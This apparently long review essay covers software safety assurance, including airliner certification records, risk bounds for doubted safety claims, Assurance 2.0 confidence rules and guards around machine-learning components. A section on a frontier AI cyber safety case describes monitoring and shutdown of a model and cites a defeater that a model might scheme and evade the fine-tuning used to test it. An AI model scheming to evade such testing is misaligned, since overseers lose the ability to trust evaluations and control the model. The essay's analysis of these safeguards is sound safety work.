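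According to an EASA notice, a software update had introduced the susceptibility to radiation. The theory excludes hardware breakdowns, but this susceptibility still counts as a software fault if the safety property includes tolerating corrupted data, as it should for flight controls. In that case, the new version was imperfect, however well the old one had performed.

### The airliner record

Despite these cases, certified software has an extensive record of safe flight. Daniels and Tudor counted 27,012 commercial jets in service and nearly 30 years of experience with DO-178B and DO-178C. They reported no aircraft destroyed in passenger service because such software failed to implement its requirements.

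Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, compared the accident record of airliners with what testing can demonstrate. Airliners then flew about 50 million hours a year. If each had 100 critical systems, and each system failed catastrophically at 10⁻⁴ per hour, a rate near the limit of what tests can rule out, there would be about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. There were actually about 40 airliner accidents a year from all causes, including pilot error.

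Rushby estimated in 2013 that the service record was long enough to support a software failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, perhaps even 10⁻⁸. He doubted that the probability of imperfection must be that small too. A low accident rate has other possible explanations. The software may contain faults that rarely cause failures, backups and pilots may prevent most failures from becoming accidents, or engineers may repair the faults before anyone is killed.

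### Finding and repairing faults in service

Bishop's paper models the last two of these. Suppose the software has *N* dangerous faults. After each failure, engineers have a probability *p*_fix of diagnosing and correctly repairing the fault, so a fault causes 1/*p*_fix failures on average before it is gone. Each failure has a probability *p*_acc of becoming an accident. Over the whole life of the fleet,

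expected accidents ≤ *N* × *p*_acc / *p*_fix

The failure rate does not appear in the formula because a fault that causes frequent failures gives engineers more chances to find it, while one that rarely causes failures takes longer to do the same total damage. This holds only if airlines ground the fleet after each failure until the repair attempt is over. Otherwise, more failures occur in the meantime, and the rate matters.

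Bishop's example has one dangerous fault, a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and ten new units entering service each month, each in use 60% of the time. He puts *p*_fix at 0.1, because engineers must reconstruct the failure from flight recordings, and *p*_acc at 0.001, because aircraft can tolerate the failure of most components.

| Months for each repair attempt | Expected failures | Expected accidents |
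|---|---|---|
| 0 (fleet grounded) | 10 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 13 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 17 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.021 |

Without repairs, a fleet growing over five years would have about 790 failures and 0.8 accidents. Bishop gives an average accident rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour with three-month repairs, close to aviation's target. That figure assumes twice as many flight hours as the paper's growth formula yields, so the rate should be about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. This is still nearly 40 times lower than the rate of 10⁻⁷ without repairs.

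Standards and regulators don't accept this argument by itself, and Bishop concedes that early users could bear a higher risk. He suggests using the argument to support a claim that critical parts of the software have no faults. If that claim is wrong, there is still about a 98% chance that no accident ever results. An assessor with a Pp of 0.9 would therefore put the chance of an accident at 0.1 × 0.021, or about 1 in 500.

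On the 737 MAX, MCAS is known to have acted on a false sensor reading on three flights. One crew recovered, and the other two aircraft crashed. That puts *p*_acc nearer to two-thirds than to 1 in 1,000, and with Bishop's *p*_fix the formula would then allow nearly seven accidents. Boeing was still working on the repair when the second aircraft crashed, more than four months after the first. The model depends on the assumption that something else will catch the failure, but pilots may not catch it if a fault in the requirements puts them in a situation that nobody trained them for.

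### What the record implies about Pp

Bishop's figures also help estimate how little evidence a clean accident record provides. If each dangerous fault has about a 1% chance of causing an accident before engineers remove it, there is a 5% chance that they would remove 300 such faults before any caused an accident.

Suppose, as a round guess, that regulators have certified 20 airliner types with extensive digital controls, and that each has 100 critical functions. At 95% confidence, a record of no accidents caused by coding errors would then be compatible with 300 dangerous coding faults among the 2,000 functions. The probability that a given function's code is free of them could be as low as 0.85. Faults too rare to have caused a failure yet would lower it further.

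Incidents set an upper limit on the estimated probability of perfection (Pp). The A320, A330, A340, 737 MAX, 777 and 787 have all had a dangerous fault in certified software or its requirements. If the other 14 of the 20 types had none, 30% of types would have been imperfect. With 100 functions per type, that implies a Pp of about 0.9965 per function, since 0.9965¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7. Undiscovered faults in any of the 20 types would lower this estimate.

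The calculation is crude because the number of types is a guess, the functions are hardly independent, and some of these faults might not meet a strict definition of catastrophic. Still, the record is difficult to reconcile with a 90% probability that all the critical software on a new airliner is perfect. For a single function, 90% or even 99% looks credible. The record cannot test the much higher figures that Rushby proposed for a small, formally verified monitor, because few of the programs in it were that simple.

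### The risk on a newly certified type

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini have argued since 2023 that regulators should put this kind of doubt into the official risk figure. A safety case for a new aircraft may conclude that the probability of an accident is at most *q*_L per flight. If the probability that this conclusion is right is at least *p*_L, and the true figure could otherwise be as high as *q*_H, then the risk on the next flight is at most

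*p*_L × *q*_L + (1 − *p*_L) × *q*_H

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, asks the reader to imagine that 90% of properly certified airliner types have an accident probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight or better, but that 10% are much worse, at 10⁻². A passenger who boards a freshly certified type, and knows nothing else about it, accepts a risk of up to

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

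This bound is ten thousand times the certified figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Proving a stricter claim, such as 10⁻⁹, would leave the bound unchanged unless the proof also made the claim more likely to be right. The slides for *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2023) set no limit on how far wrong the claim could be, which raised the bound to 0.1. A 2024 paper by Bishop and colleagues used 99% confidence in 10⁻⁹ with a worst case of 10⁻³, and the bound was still 10⁻⁵.

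Safe operation then lowers the bound. The bound falls quickly if every bad type has an accident probability of exactly 10⁻², but more slowly under conservative Bayesian inference, where the worst case shifts to milder flaws as safe flights accumulate. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, provides the mathematics for this inference. Applying it to Strigini's example gives the last column of this table.

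| Flights without an accident | Risk on the next flight if bad types are at exactly 10⁻² | Risk if bad types can be anywhere up to 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 100 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

So the cautious bound comes within a factor of five of the figure the regulator certified only after about 100,000 flights. The reasoning is the same as in bootstrapping, with a small failure probability in place of perfection. Airlines already introduce new aircraft types gradually, but the official figure does not reflect this.

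The 10⁻² is an illustration, and for airliners it seems far too pessimistic. The 737 MAX had two crashes in roughly half a million flights, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per flight. If that rate is typical of a failed claim, 10% doubt raises the risk on a new type to about 5 × 10⁻⁷, five times the certified figure. Aircraft also make test flights before they carry passengers, and a thousand of these, if they resembled normal service, would lower the bound from 10⁻³ to 3.9 × 10⁻⁵. Bishop and colleagues remark that wrong safety claims usually seem not to be very dangerously wrong. Their formula holds whatever the numbers are, but how alarming its result should be depends on *q*_H, which nobody has measured.

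In the slides for the 2024 paper, Bishop and colleagues also consider why certification treats an accepted claim as simply true. They mention commercial and political pressure, and many experts' unease about assigning probabilities to their own ignorance. They think this fiction favours some forms of corruption but allow that it may prevent others. An official who could accept "90% confidence", for example, would presumably face pressure to accept 85%.

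### Backup claims

The backup claims that Strigini recommends limit *q*_H. In one example, an engineer argues that even if the claim of 10⁻⁷ were wrong, other facts about the system would still support 10⁻⁴. The backup would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain. Regulators like to see such arguments anyway, and Strigini thinks they are right.

In the 90%/10% example, a completely reliable backup claim of 10⁻⁴ reduces the risk on the first flight from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵. If the backup claim itself has a 10% chance of being wrong whenever the main one is, the bound becomes

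0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × (0.9 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.1 × 10⁻²) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the 1% chance that both claims fail. An engineer could add a third claim that is more modest and more certain, and Bishop and colleagues recommend chains of claims like this. The benefit is temporary, because after about 10,000 safe flights, experience alone makes an accident probability above 10⁻⁴ implausible, and the backup claim adds almost nothing.

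*Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, a workshop paper by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), argues that evidence for even a modest level of safety improves the bound during early operation. This makes backup claims attractive, because ordinary testing can provide evidence for 10⁻⁴.

The backup claim has to remain true under whatever conditions make the main claim false. Boeing's analysis of MCAS relied on pilots to recognise a malfunction and counter it within seconds. This was in effect a backup claim, but it relied on the same incomplete understanding of what a false sensor reading would do in the cockpit, where several warnings went off at once. A claim based on a second sensor, or on a hard limit to how far MCAS could move the tail, would have depended much less on that understanding.

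### Airworthiness Directives and other missing data

To use any of these formulas, a regulator needs to know how often accepted safety claims have failed, and how badly. Bishop and colleagues suggest looking for this information in Airworthiness Directives, the legally binding orders by which regulators make operators correct an unsafe condition. The orders about the 777, the 787 and the A320 were all Airworthiness Directives. Bishop had already proposed in 2013 that analysing the FAA's directives could give a value for *N*, the number of dangerous faults. Strigini's slides from June 2025 list a report on the directives as future work, and it does not seem to have appeared.

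Such an analysis would be the most useful addition to the evidence in this area, but it would have to do more than count directives. An analyst would have to separate software faults from hardware faults, and requirements errors from coding errors, and judge how likely each fault was to cause an accident. The analyst would also have to compare the number of directives with the number of certified functions that have never needed one.

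A fault's severity can be contentious. In 2026, the FAA investigated a fault in some 737 MAX aircraft that could make an automated flight guidance system disengage during an aborted landing, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*. *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency decided pilots remain in control when this happens. Under that decision, the fault does not count against perfection with respect to catastrophic failures. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) describes it as one of many bugs that have led American airlines to avoid updating their flight management software.

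Directives cover only faults that somebody has noticed. An airworthiness manager told Pierobon, in *Software in Continuing Airworthiness Management*, that operators normally have no system for monitoring software reliability specifically. A cockpit alert may show that a transponder has stopped working but not whether software caused the failure. Technicians may then replace the unit or reload the program, and the failure is recorded as an equipment problem. The manager added that failures traceable to software alone are relatively rare in service. This is encouraging, but such failures would also seem rare if operators couldn't trace them.

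### What AI audits of reviewed code can add

Another way to look for hidden faults is to examine old code with a new method. Claude's proof project found hundreds of bugs in open-source libraries whose code many people had already used and read. Long service and repeated checks of the same kind had evidently made these libraries look more reliable than they were.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to certified software. The developers of those libraries did not have to trace each line to a requirement or achieve the test coverage that DO-178C demands. Many of the bugs also involve malformed inputs that an attacker might send but an aircraft's sensors might never produce. The number of bugs found is not enough to determine how many remain, or what share of the libraries had none.

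No comparable AI audit of certified flight software seems to be public. Such an audit could measure the probability of perfection much more directly than accident statistics do. Suppose an audit has an 80% chance of exposing the fault in any dangerously imperfect program, which researchers could check by planting realistic faults. If auditors examined 100 certified programs and found no dangerous faults, they could be 95% confident that at most 3.7% of certified programs are dangerously imperfect. If they found dangerous faults in ten, they would estimate the share at about 12%. Manufacturers would have to give the auditors access to the code and the hazard analysis, because auditors who took the requirements as given would have passed MCAS.

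## From confidence in the safety argument to a probability of perfection

Until somebody publishes an audit like that, an assessor has to estimate a new system's probability of perfection (Pp) mainly from the developers' safety argument. Bloomfield and Rushby do this in one step, estimating a 5% chance that the system contains faults if we are 95% confident that assurance has worked. They base their predictions about future failures on that 5%. Whether it is the right figure depends on exactly what the assessor is 95% confident of.

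### What the 95% has to refer to

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, spell out the step. The final conclusion of the argument, or top claim, is that the software has no fault that could lead to a critical failure. Confidence is a probability, so

P(software is faulty) = 1 − confidence in the top claim

With this top claim, the step is true by definition. But many safety arguments end in a weaker claim, such as that the remaining risk is acceptable or that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴. Software can satisfy either claim and still contain a dangerous fault. An assessor who is 95% confident that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴ might even be certain that the software is faulty. The chance of survival could then be as low as about 0.95 × 0.37 = 0.35 over 10,000 demands and practically zero over a million. With 95% confidence in perfection, both chances are at least 0.95.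 *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) rightly counts the choice of top claim among the uncertainties in a safety case.

"Assurance has worked" could also mean that the argument is sound, which is a different thing from its conclusion being true. Suppose the developers measured test coverage on the source code, although the argument needed it for the compiled code. The argument is then flawed, but the compiled code may be perfect all the same. If a sound argument guarantees that there are no dangerous faults,

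P(software is faulty) = P(argument is flawed) × P(software is faulty | argument is flawed)

The second factor can't exceed 1, so 95% confidence in the argument means *at most* a 5% chance of faults. If one flawed argument in five concerned faulty software, the chance would be 1%, and Pp would be 0.99. Nobody has measured that fraction, so a cautious assessor sets it to 1. (If the steps of the argument only make its conclusion likely, the software could be faulty even though every premise is true, and the assessor has to add the probability of that.)

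Accepting the conversion would reduce how much testing a regulator needs. Bloomfield and Rushby note that early nuclear regulators in effect assumed that protection software was faulty, and typically asked for tests to show a pfd below 10⁻³. If they had accepted 90% confidence from scrutiny, they could have reached the same overall figure by showing that the software, if faulty, had a pfd below 10⁻². Showing this with 99% statistical confidence takes about 460 failure-free tests instead of 4,600. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the calculation is simplified, because it treats beliefs about the probability of perfection and about the pfd of faulty software as separable.

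### How an assurance case joins evidence to a claim

An assurance case is roughly a tree, with the top claim at its root. Each claim rests on subclaims, and the lowest subclaims rest on evidence, such as test results, review records or proofs. A step may have a side-claim, which states a condition for the step to be valid. If developers divide "the system is safe" into one subclaim for each hazard, the side-claim is that they have found all the hazards.

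Evidence usually enters a safety argument in two stages, first as a claim about something measured and then as a claim about something useful. For example, developers might claim that their tests achieved MC/DC, the coverage measure for Level A software, and infer from this that the software contains no unreachable code. Such code is dangerous because a fault might activate it. The inference relies on a side-claim that they measured coverage on the compiled code.

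In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use a story from the Second World War to show why they keep the two stages separate. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft. It had data only on the aircraft that returned, which had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. These figures seemed to favour armouring the fuselage, but they showed where an aircraft could be hit and still return. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended armouring the areas where the returning aircraft had the fewest holes.

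### Judging a case under Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging such cases. It has four parts: logical soundness, probability, a search for counter-arguments, and an assessment of the remaining doubts.

Reviewers first check that the subclaims and side-claim of each step together entail the claim above them. They then judge whether the evidence and reasons given for each step are good enough to accept. The standard is "indefeasible" justification, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision.

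Good evidence must also discriminate between a claim and its opposite. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example with invented numbers, which imply that the assessor is about 98.5% confident in a program before testing. Passing the tests raises this to 99.5%. But an incorrect program would also have had a 33% chance of passing, because the specification might be wrong and the method for judging test results might share the mistake. If the developers test only after establishing that the specification is easy to test against, that chance falls to 13%, and a pass leaves a doubt of 0.15% instead of 0.5%.

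Reviewers also look for "defeaters", reasons why some part of the argument may be wrong. For the reverse-thrust software, a defeater might be that the sensors register no weight after a light touchdown. Until somebody investigates it, the claim it challenges and everything that depends on that claim count as unsupported. The developers can refute the defeater, or change the argument or the system. If the risk is small enough, they can accept the defeater as a residual doubt. For instance, they might accept ten static analysis warnings that people have had to check by hand, but not a hundred.

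Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to leave residual doubts out of the probability calculation if the risk is negligible. This is reasonable for a claim about risk, but an assessor who wants a probability of perfection should be stricter. A fault that would cause a failure once in ten million flights may pose a negligible risk to each passenger, yet a large fleet will probably encounter it. The assessor therefore has to include in the calculation the chance that a residual doubt corresponds to such a fault.

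Bloomfield and Rushby hold that confidence can't be reduced to a single attribute or measurement. They calculate probabilities only for cases that have passed the logical review, mainly to compare arguments, find weak spots and decide how much effort a less critical system deserves. In 2024, they stressed that the absolute values of these probabilities "carry little significance".

### Adding up the doubts

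Their original rules for combining probabilities are simple. Suppose a claim needs *n* subclaims to be true, and the assessor's doubts about them are *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on. (A doubt is 1 minus the confidence, and side-claims count as subclaims here.) The chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of the doubts, so

doubt in the claim ≤ *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ

This holds however the doubts are related, and it is the rule behind Rushby's budget for the ways a proof can mislead. If the subclaims are independent, the assessor can multiply the confidences instead:

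confidence in the claim = (1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₙ)

The two rules give nearly the same result when the doubts are small. With three subclaims and a side-claim, each at 95% confidence, adding the doubts gives 80% overall confidence and multiplying the confidences gives 81%.

Both rules work poorly for large arguments. Suppose every claim rests on three subclaims and a side-claim, and the assessor has 99% confidence in each item at the bottom. Under the product rule, confidence falls to 96% one level up, then to 85%, 52% and 7%. With four levels, the tree has 256 items at the bottom, and the sum of doubts gives no confidence at all. Both rules give the same result however the items are arranged. Deleting a branch of evidence raises the result, so a more thorough case can look worse.

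Bloomfield and Rushby ask how modern aircraft can be so safe if confidence comes out so low. Part of their answer is that flight controls repeat their calculations many times a second and have a lot of redundancy, so small errors correct themselves and a fault may not cause a failure. A more basic reason is that the 7% is the probability that all 256 premises are true, which is only a lower bound on the probability of perfection. A false premise about a training record or a tool's settings can invalidate an argument even when nothing is wrong with the software.

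In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried both rules on part of a safety case for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The whole case is meant to show that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They examined the claim that if a new type of attack appears, the company will detect it and take the model offline within seven days. Monitoring must detect the attack within one day, staff must update the safety case within the next five, and the company must switch the model off within one more. The argument has seven parts: an assessment of the evidence and a side-claim for each of the three steps, and a further side-claim that no time passes between the steps.

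With illustrative confidences, mostly between 60% and 90%, the product came to about 20% and the sum of doubts to zero. Barrett and colleagues then asked what it would take to reach 95%. If all seven parts are equally uncertain, the sum of doubts requires

1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 99.29%

in each, and the product requires the seventh root of 0.95, or 99.27%. They expected this to be extremely difficult, partly because some of the estimates are forecasts of human behaviour, such as whether executives would really shut down a product that earns money. A case with seventy parts would need about 99.93% in each.

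Barrett and colleagues mistakenly say that the sum-of-doubts bound assumes independent claims, but this doesn't affect these figures. Even a result of 95% would have been confidence that a company can react within a week, not a probability of perfection. The claim about reacting within a week supports a top claim about acceptable risk.

### Choosing a rule that fits the argument

By August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either rule for general use. The method in their December 2025 report starts with why a claim has several subclaims. Sometimes the subclaims are separate conditions that must all be true. In other cases they are different lines of evidence for the same thing, so adding one should increase confidence.

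Their main example is again the claim that a program has no unreachable code. Testing has fallen slightly short of the desired coverage, so the developers add static analysis, which works differently. The assessor is 95% confident in the claim on the basis of the tests and 90% confident on the basis of the analysis. If the two methods miss things independently, the remaining doubt is the product of the doubts:

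0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

Confidence is then 99.5%. The assessor also has to judge the side-claim that the two methods are different enough. With 90% confidence in that, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply again and get

0.995 × 0.90 ≈ 89.5%

They comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the side-claim is low. In fact, multiplying 0.90 by 0.995 gives about 90%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. The multiplication assumes that the claim gets no support if the methods overlap. If overlap is the only worry, the tests still justify 95% in that case, and the total should be about 0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 99%. The lower figure is a safe bound, but using it would discourage an assessor from asking for useful evidence.

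The next table uses another of their examples, in which a claim has three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%. The choice of rule changes the remaining doubt by a factor of 150.

| How the subclaims support the claim | Rule | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and nothing is known about how they are related | Sum of doubts | 55% | 45% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Product of confidences | 61% | 39% |
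| All must be true, and each builds on the one before | Chain of conditional confidences | 76% | 24% |
| Each deals with a separate share of the concerns | Weighted average | 86.5% | 13.5% |
| They support the same claim but overlap completely | Highest single confidence | 90% | 10% |
| They support the same claim independently | Product of doubts | 99.7% | 0.3% |

(For the chain, confidence in the second subclaim rises to 89% if the first is true, and confidence in the third rises to 95% if both are.)

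The weighted average is correct for only one meaning of "confidence in a subclaim". Bloomfield and Rushby apply it to an argument about two hazards, where 60% of the risk comes from the first alone, 30% from the second alone and 10% from everything else. With 90%, 95% and 80% confidence in the three subclaims, the average is 90.5%. But if 80% is the probability that the software has no fault in the last group, the probability that it has no fault anywhere can't be more than 80%. For the average to be correct, 80% must be the share of the concerns in that group that the evidence has eliminated, which leaves a doubt of 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% there. Bloomfield and Rushby's diagrams show this share, but an assessor who is asked for "confidence in the subclaim" could easily give the probability instead.

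The 2025 report also returns to Barrett and colleagues' example. Detecting the attack, updating the safety case and switching off the model must all succeed, and each step depends on the one before, so the chain is the right rule. The original confidences were already conditional on the preceding steps, so the result is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 22%, the same as under the old product rule. The new method helps only where an argument has several lines of evidence for one claim, or where its subclaims divide up the concerns.

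For more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, which records how each uncertain quantity affects the others. They insist that somebody has to design the network for the particular argument, because an assurance case's diagram doesn't show those dependencies.

### A panel of language models as estimators

All these rules need starting numbers. Earlier researchers had asked certifiers and other experts for them, but the estimates differed widely. Barrett and colleagues instead used a panel of 50 simulated experts, all copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date. They assigned the copies 40 different roles, such as economist or futurist. Each copy estimated the probability of an event. In the next round, each copy was given a summary of the others' answers and could revise its own. The process ended when the standard deviation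 of the estimates fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to experts whose answers had changed less between rounds.

The panel answered 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended and since resolved. On these questions, the panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasts, even though the people on Metaculus could use more recent news. The panel's answers also tended to vary more on the questions it got wrong, though the evidence for this was borderline (p = 0.053).

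The panel then considered eight defeaters from the cyber safety case. It judged seven of them 62% to 73% likely to be justified, including one that cyber risks may outpace monitoring. It gave a 19% likelihood to the eighth, that a model might scheme and evade the fine-tuning used to test it. When the researchers ran the procedure ten times, the estimates typically varied by only four to seven points.

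Barrett and colleagues present this consistency as an advantage over human experts, and it does let an outsider check how a figure was produced. But fifty copies of one model have the same training and can share a misconception, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The weighting also favours an expert that never changes its answer.

Calibration on news events doesn't establish calibration on software faults either, and the test was far too small for the confidence levels that matter. Showing with 95% confidence that claims made at the 99.3% level are right at least that often would take about 430 such claims, all correct. The panel would rarely make one, because it favoured less extreme probabilities than Metaculus did. A newer model might forecast much better, but it would need the same kind of test on claims about software whose faults are now known. For now, a panel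 like this seems more useful for suggesting which doubts to investigate first, a use Barrett and colleagues also propose.

### Do the calculations deserve trust?

The best-known criticism is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA report that became a journal article in 2017. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence and found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. The methods' inventors had usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment or a historical study. When Graydon and Holloway changed the inputs in many of those examples, they got implausible answers.

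In one group of counterexamples, a claim has many subclaims, say 20, and all but one are well supported. Several methods still give high confidence in the claim, because the strong subclaims outweigh the weak one. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that users of Assurance 2.0 would never calculate confidence for such a case, because reviewers would not have accepted the weak subclaim as true.

This deals with a single bad subclaim but not with many slightly doubtful ones. Suppose reviewers accept all 20 subclaims with 95% confidence in each, so the average is also 95%. If the argument needs every subclaim to be true and they are independent, the probability that all 20 are true is only 36%. A logical review can't detect this problem because no individual subclaim looks weak.

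Another counterexample depends on how an author divides up an argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% have an average of 72.5%. If the author splits the first into ten smaller ones, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived and say that confidence in each smaller piece would be lower. Their own weighted average is a better answer to the counterexample, because the result stays at 72.5% if the ten pieces together keep the weight of the original subclaim.

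In Graydon and Holloway's most striking example, one method gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when the assessor was 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete. When they cut the 85% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule would give 76.5% in the first case and 0.009% in the second, although they would have rejected the second as unsound. The 0.009% is sensible as confidence in the argument, but it doesn't mean that the system is 99.991% likely to be dangerous, because a system can be safe even if nobody has listed all its hazards.

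The replies answer most of the counterexamples, but not the complaint that nobody has tested these methods. The 2025 report also relies on illustrative examples, and Bloomfield and Rushby say the numbers in one of them were "plucked from the air". Many practitioners are sceptical too. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, 13 of whom had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one a positive view.

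Bloomfield and Rushby defend the use of numbers partly by citing the Bay of Pigs invasion. Before it, people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to a serious strategic mistake. They also cite the Challenger accident as an example on the other side, because managers had relied on calculated risks that were far too low, while engineers had serious worries that they had not expressed as numbers.

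The theory of perfection requires a numerical probability. Bloomfield and Rushby say that prior confidence in the absence of faults must exceed 0.9 for conservative Bayesian inference to give useful predictions. They also concede that it may be hard to reach a figure that high using general rules for combining doubts, and they expect the final decision about whether a case is good enough to be a "holistic human assessment". In practice, a Pp of 0.95 is therefore likely to be somebody's overall judgment after studying the case. That judgment can still be checked with arithmetic. An assessor who claims 95%, but whose argument depends on 20 independent premises at 95% each, has to explain why most of them could be false without leaving a dangerous fault in the software.

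## Systems that contain machine learning

Certifiers can judge a conventional program by studying its requirements, design and code. Nobody can study a trained neural network this way, so Bloomfield and Rushby do not claim perfection for one. They think an argument that a component has no dangerous faults requires near-complete understanding of how it works, which they consider infeasible at present for anything that learns its behaviour from examples.

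### Why a learned component gets no claim of perfection

To build a pedestrian detector, developers collect a large set of labelled images, and a training program adjusts millions or even billions of numerical weights until the network labels the images correctly. They hope it will do as well on similar images, but they have no strong method to guarantee this. The developers don't write down what a pedestrian looks like, and no individual weight implements a requirement, so reviewers can't trace requirements to code and back as DO-178C demands. Researchers have begun to link groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby think this work is still some way from providing the understanding that assurance requires.

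Salako and Muhammad go further in their 2026 method for assessing classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories), which has the assessor rule out perfection at the start and set a floor for the error probability. They cite a comparison of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets, which found persistent errors. There is also a theoretical reason for a floor, because even the best possible classifier will sometimes be wrong when the same blurred image could show either a pedestrian or a post.

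Even a tiny error rate produces regular mistakes when a system makes enough decisions. Suppose a detector makes ten decisions a second and gets one in a billion wrong. It will make a mistake about every 28,000 hours, so a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive an hour a day will have one roughly every month. Whether the mistake hurts anybody depends on the rest of the car, which is where Bloomfield and Rushby look for safety.

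### A simple guard around an untrusted component

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives on assurance. From the trustworthiness perspective, developers try to make the learned component itself reliable enough through careful training, fine-tuning, built-in restrictions and analysis. From the dependability perspective, engineers assume that the component will sometimes fail and surround it with simpler components that they can assure by conventional means. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby call the two aims "safe AI" and "safe use of AI", and urge engineers to pursue the second. This approach is older than machine learning; engineers used it when they built commercial software of unknown quality into critical systems.

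The most important of these simpler components is a guard, a monitor that can also intervene. Suppose a learned controller flies an unmanned aircraft that is safe while it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system can take over at the boundary. Engineers can examine both in the traditional way, and after enough scrutiny an assessor may call the guard possibly perfect.

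The *p*_A × *p*_B result for a fallible system with a possibly perfect backup then applies. If the controller would let the aircraft leave its airspace on one flight in 1,000, and the guard has a 10⁻⁴ probability of imperfection, the chance that the aircraft leaves its airspace is at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, plus an allowance for anything the two share, such as a satellite navigation receiver.

Perfection is a particularly useful claim for a guard because developers keep retraining the learned component it guards. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that a safety subsystem's success rate depends on which failures the learned component produces, and that these failures change as the component evolves. A success rate measured before an update may therefore be wrong afterwards. A perfect guard handles every situation in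 its specified range, so retraining can change *p*_A but not *p*_B.

Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible. For example, an autonomous shuttle bus needs to recognise cyclists and pedestrians if it shares the road, but it doesn't need sophisticated perception if it runs on its own isolated track.

### When the guard has to see

A self-driving car on an ordinary street is much harder to guard. Its software builds a picture of the nearby road, with the positions and likely movements of other road users, and plans its driving from that picture. A conventional guard can check whether a planned manoeuvre leaves enough braking distance to every object in the picture. But if the learned perception system has missed a pedestrian, the guard will approve a manoeuvre that hits them.

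In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the next four and a half seconds, the software classified her as a vehicle, "other", a vehicle again, a bicycle, unknown, and a bicycle again. Because the classification kept changing, the software never established where she was heading. A guard that relied on the same tracking would not have predicted the collision, so it would not have acted to prevent it.

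The alternative is a guard with its own simple sensors. Automatic emergency braking can use radar and a conventional control program, and American rules will require it on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, think engineers could strongly assure such a system for narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph. It may still cause a rear-end collision by braking harshly or for no reason. It also does not protect against most other dangers. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current systems gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against being hit from the side at a junction.

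Limited coverage weakens the whole argument. If *c* is the share of the learned system's dangerous failures that fall within the guard's scope, and *f*_A is the rate of those failures, the rate of accidents is at most

*f*_A × [(1 − *c*) + *c* × *p*_B]

If *f*_A is 10⁻⁵ per hour and *p*_B is 10⁻⁴, a guard that covers 90% of the failures lowers the bound only to 10⁻⁶, and being certain that the guard is perfect would hardly lower it further. Covering 99.9% would lower it to about 10⁻⁸. For comparison, American drivers have about 1.1 fatalities per hundred million miles, or 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 30 mph. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may expect self-driving cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer, which is close to what aviation requires.

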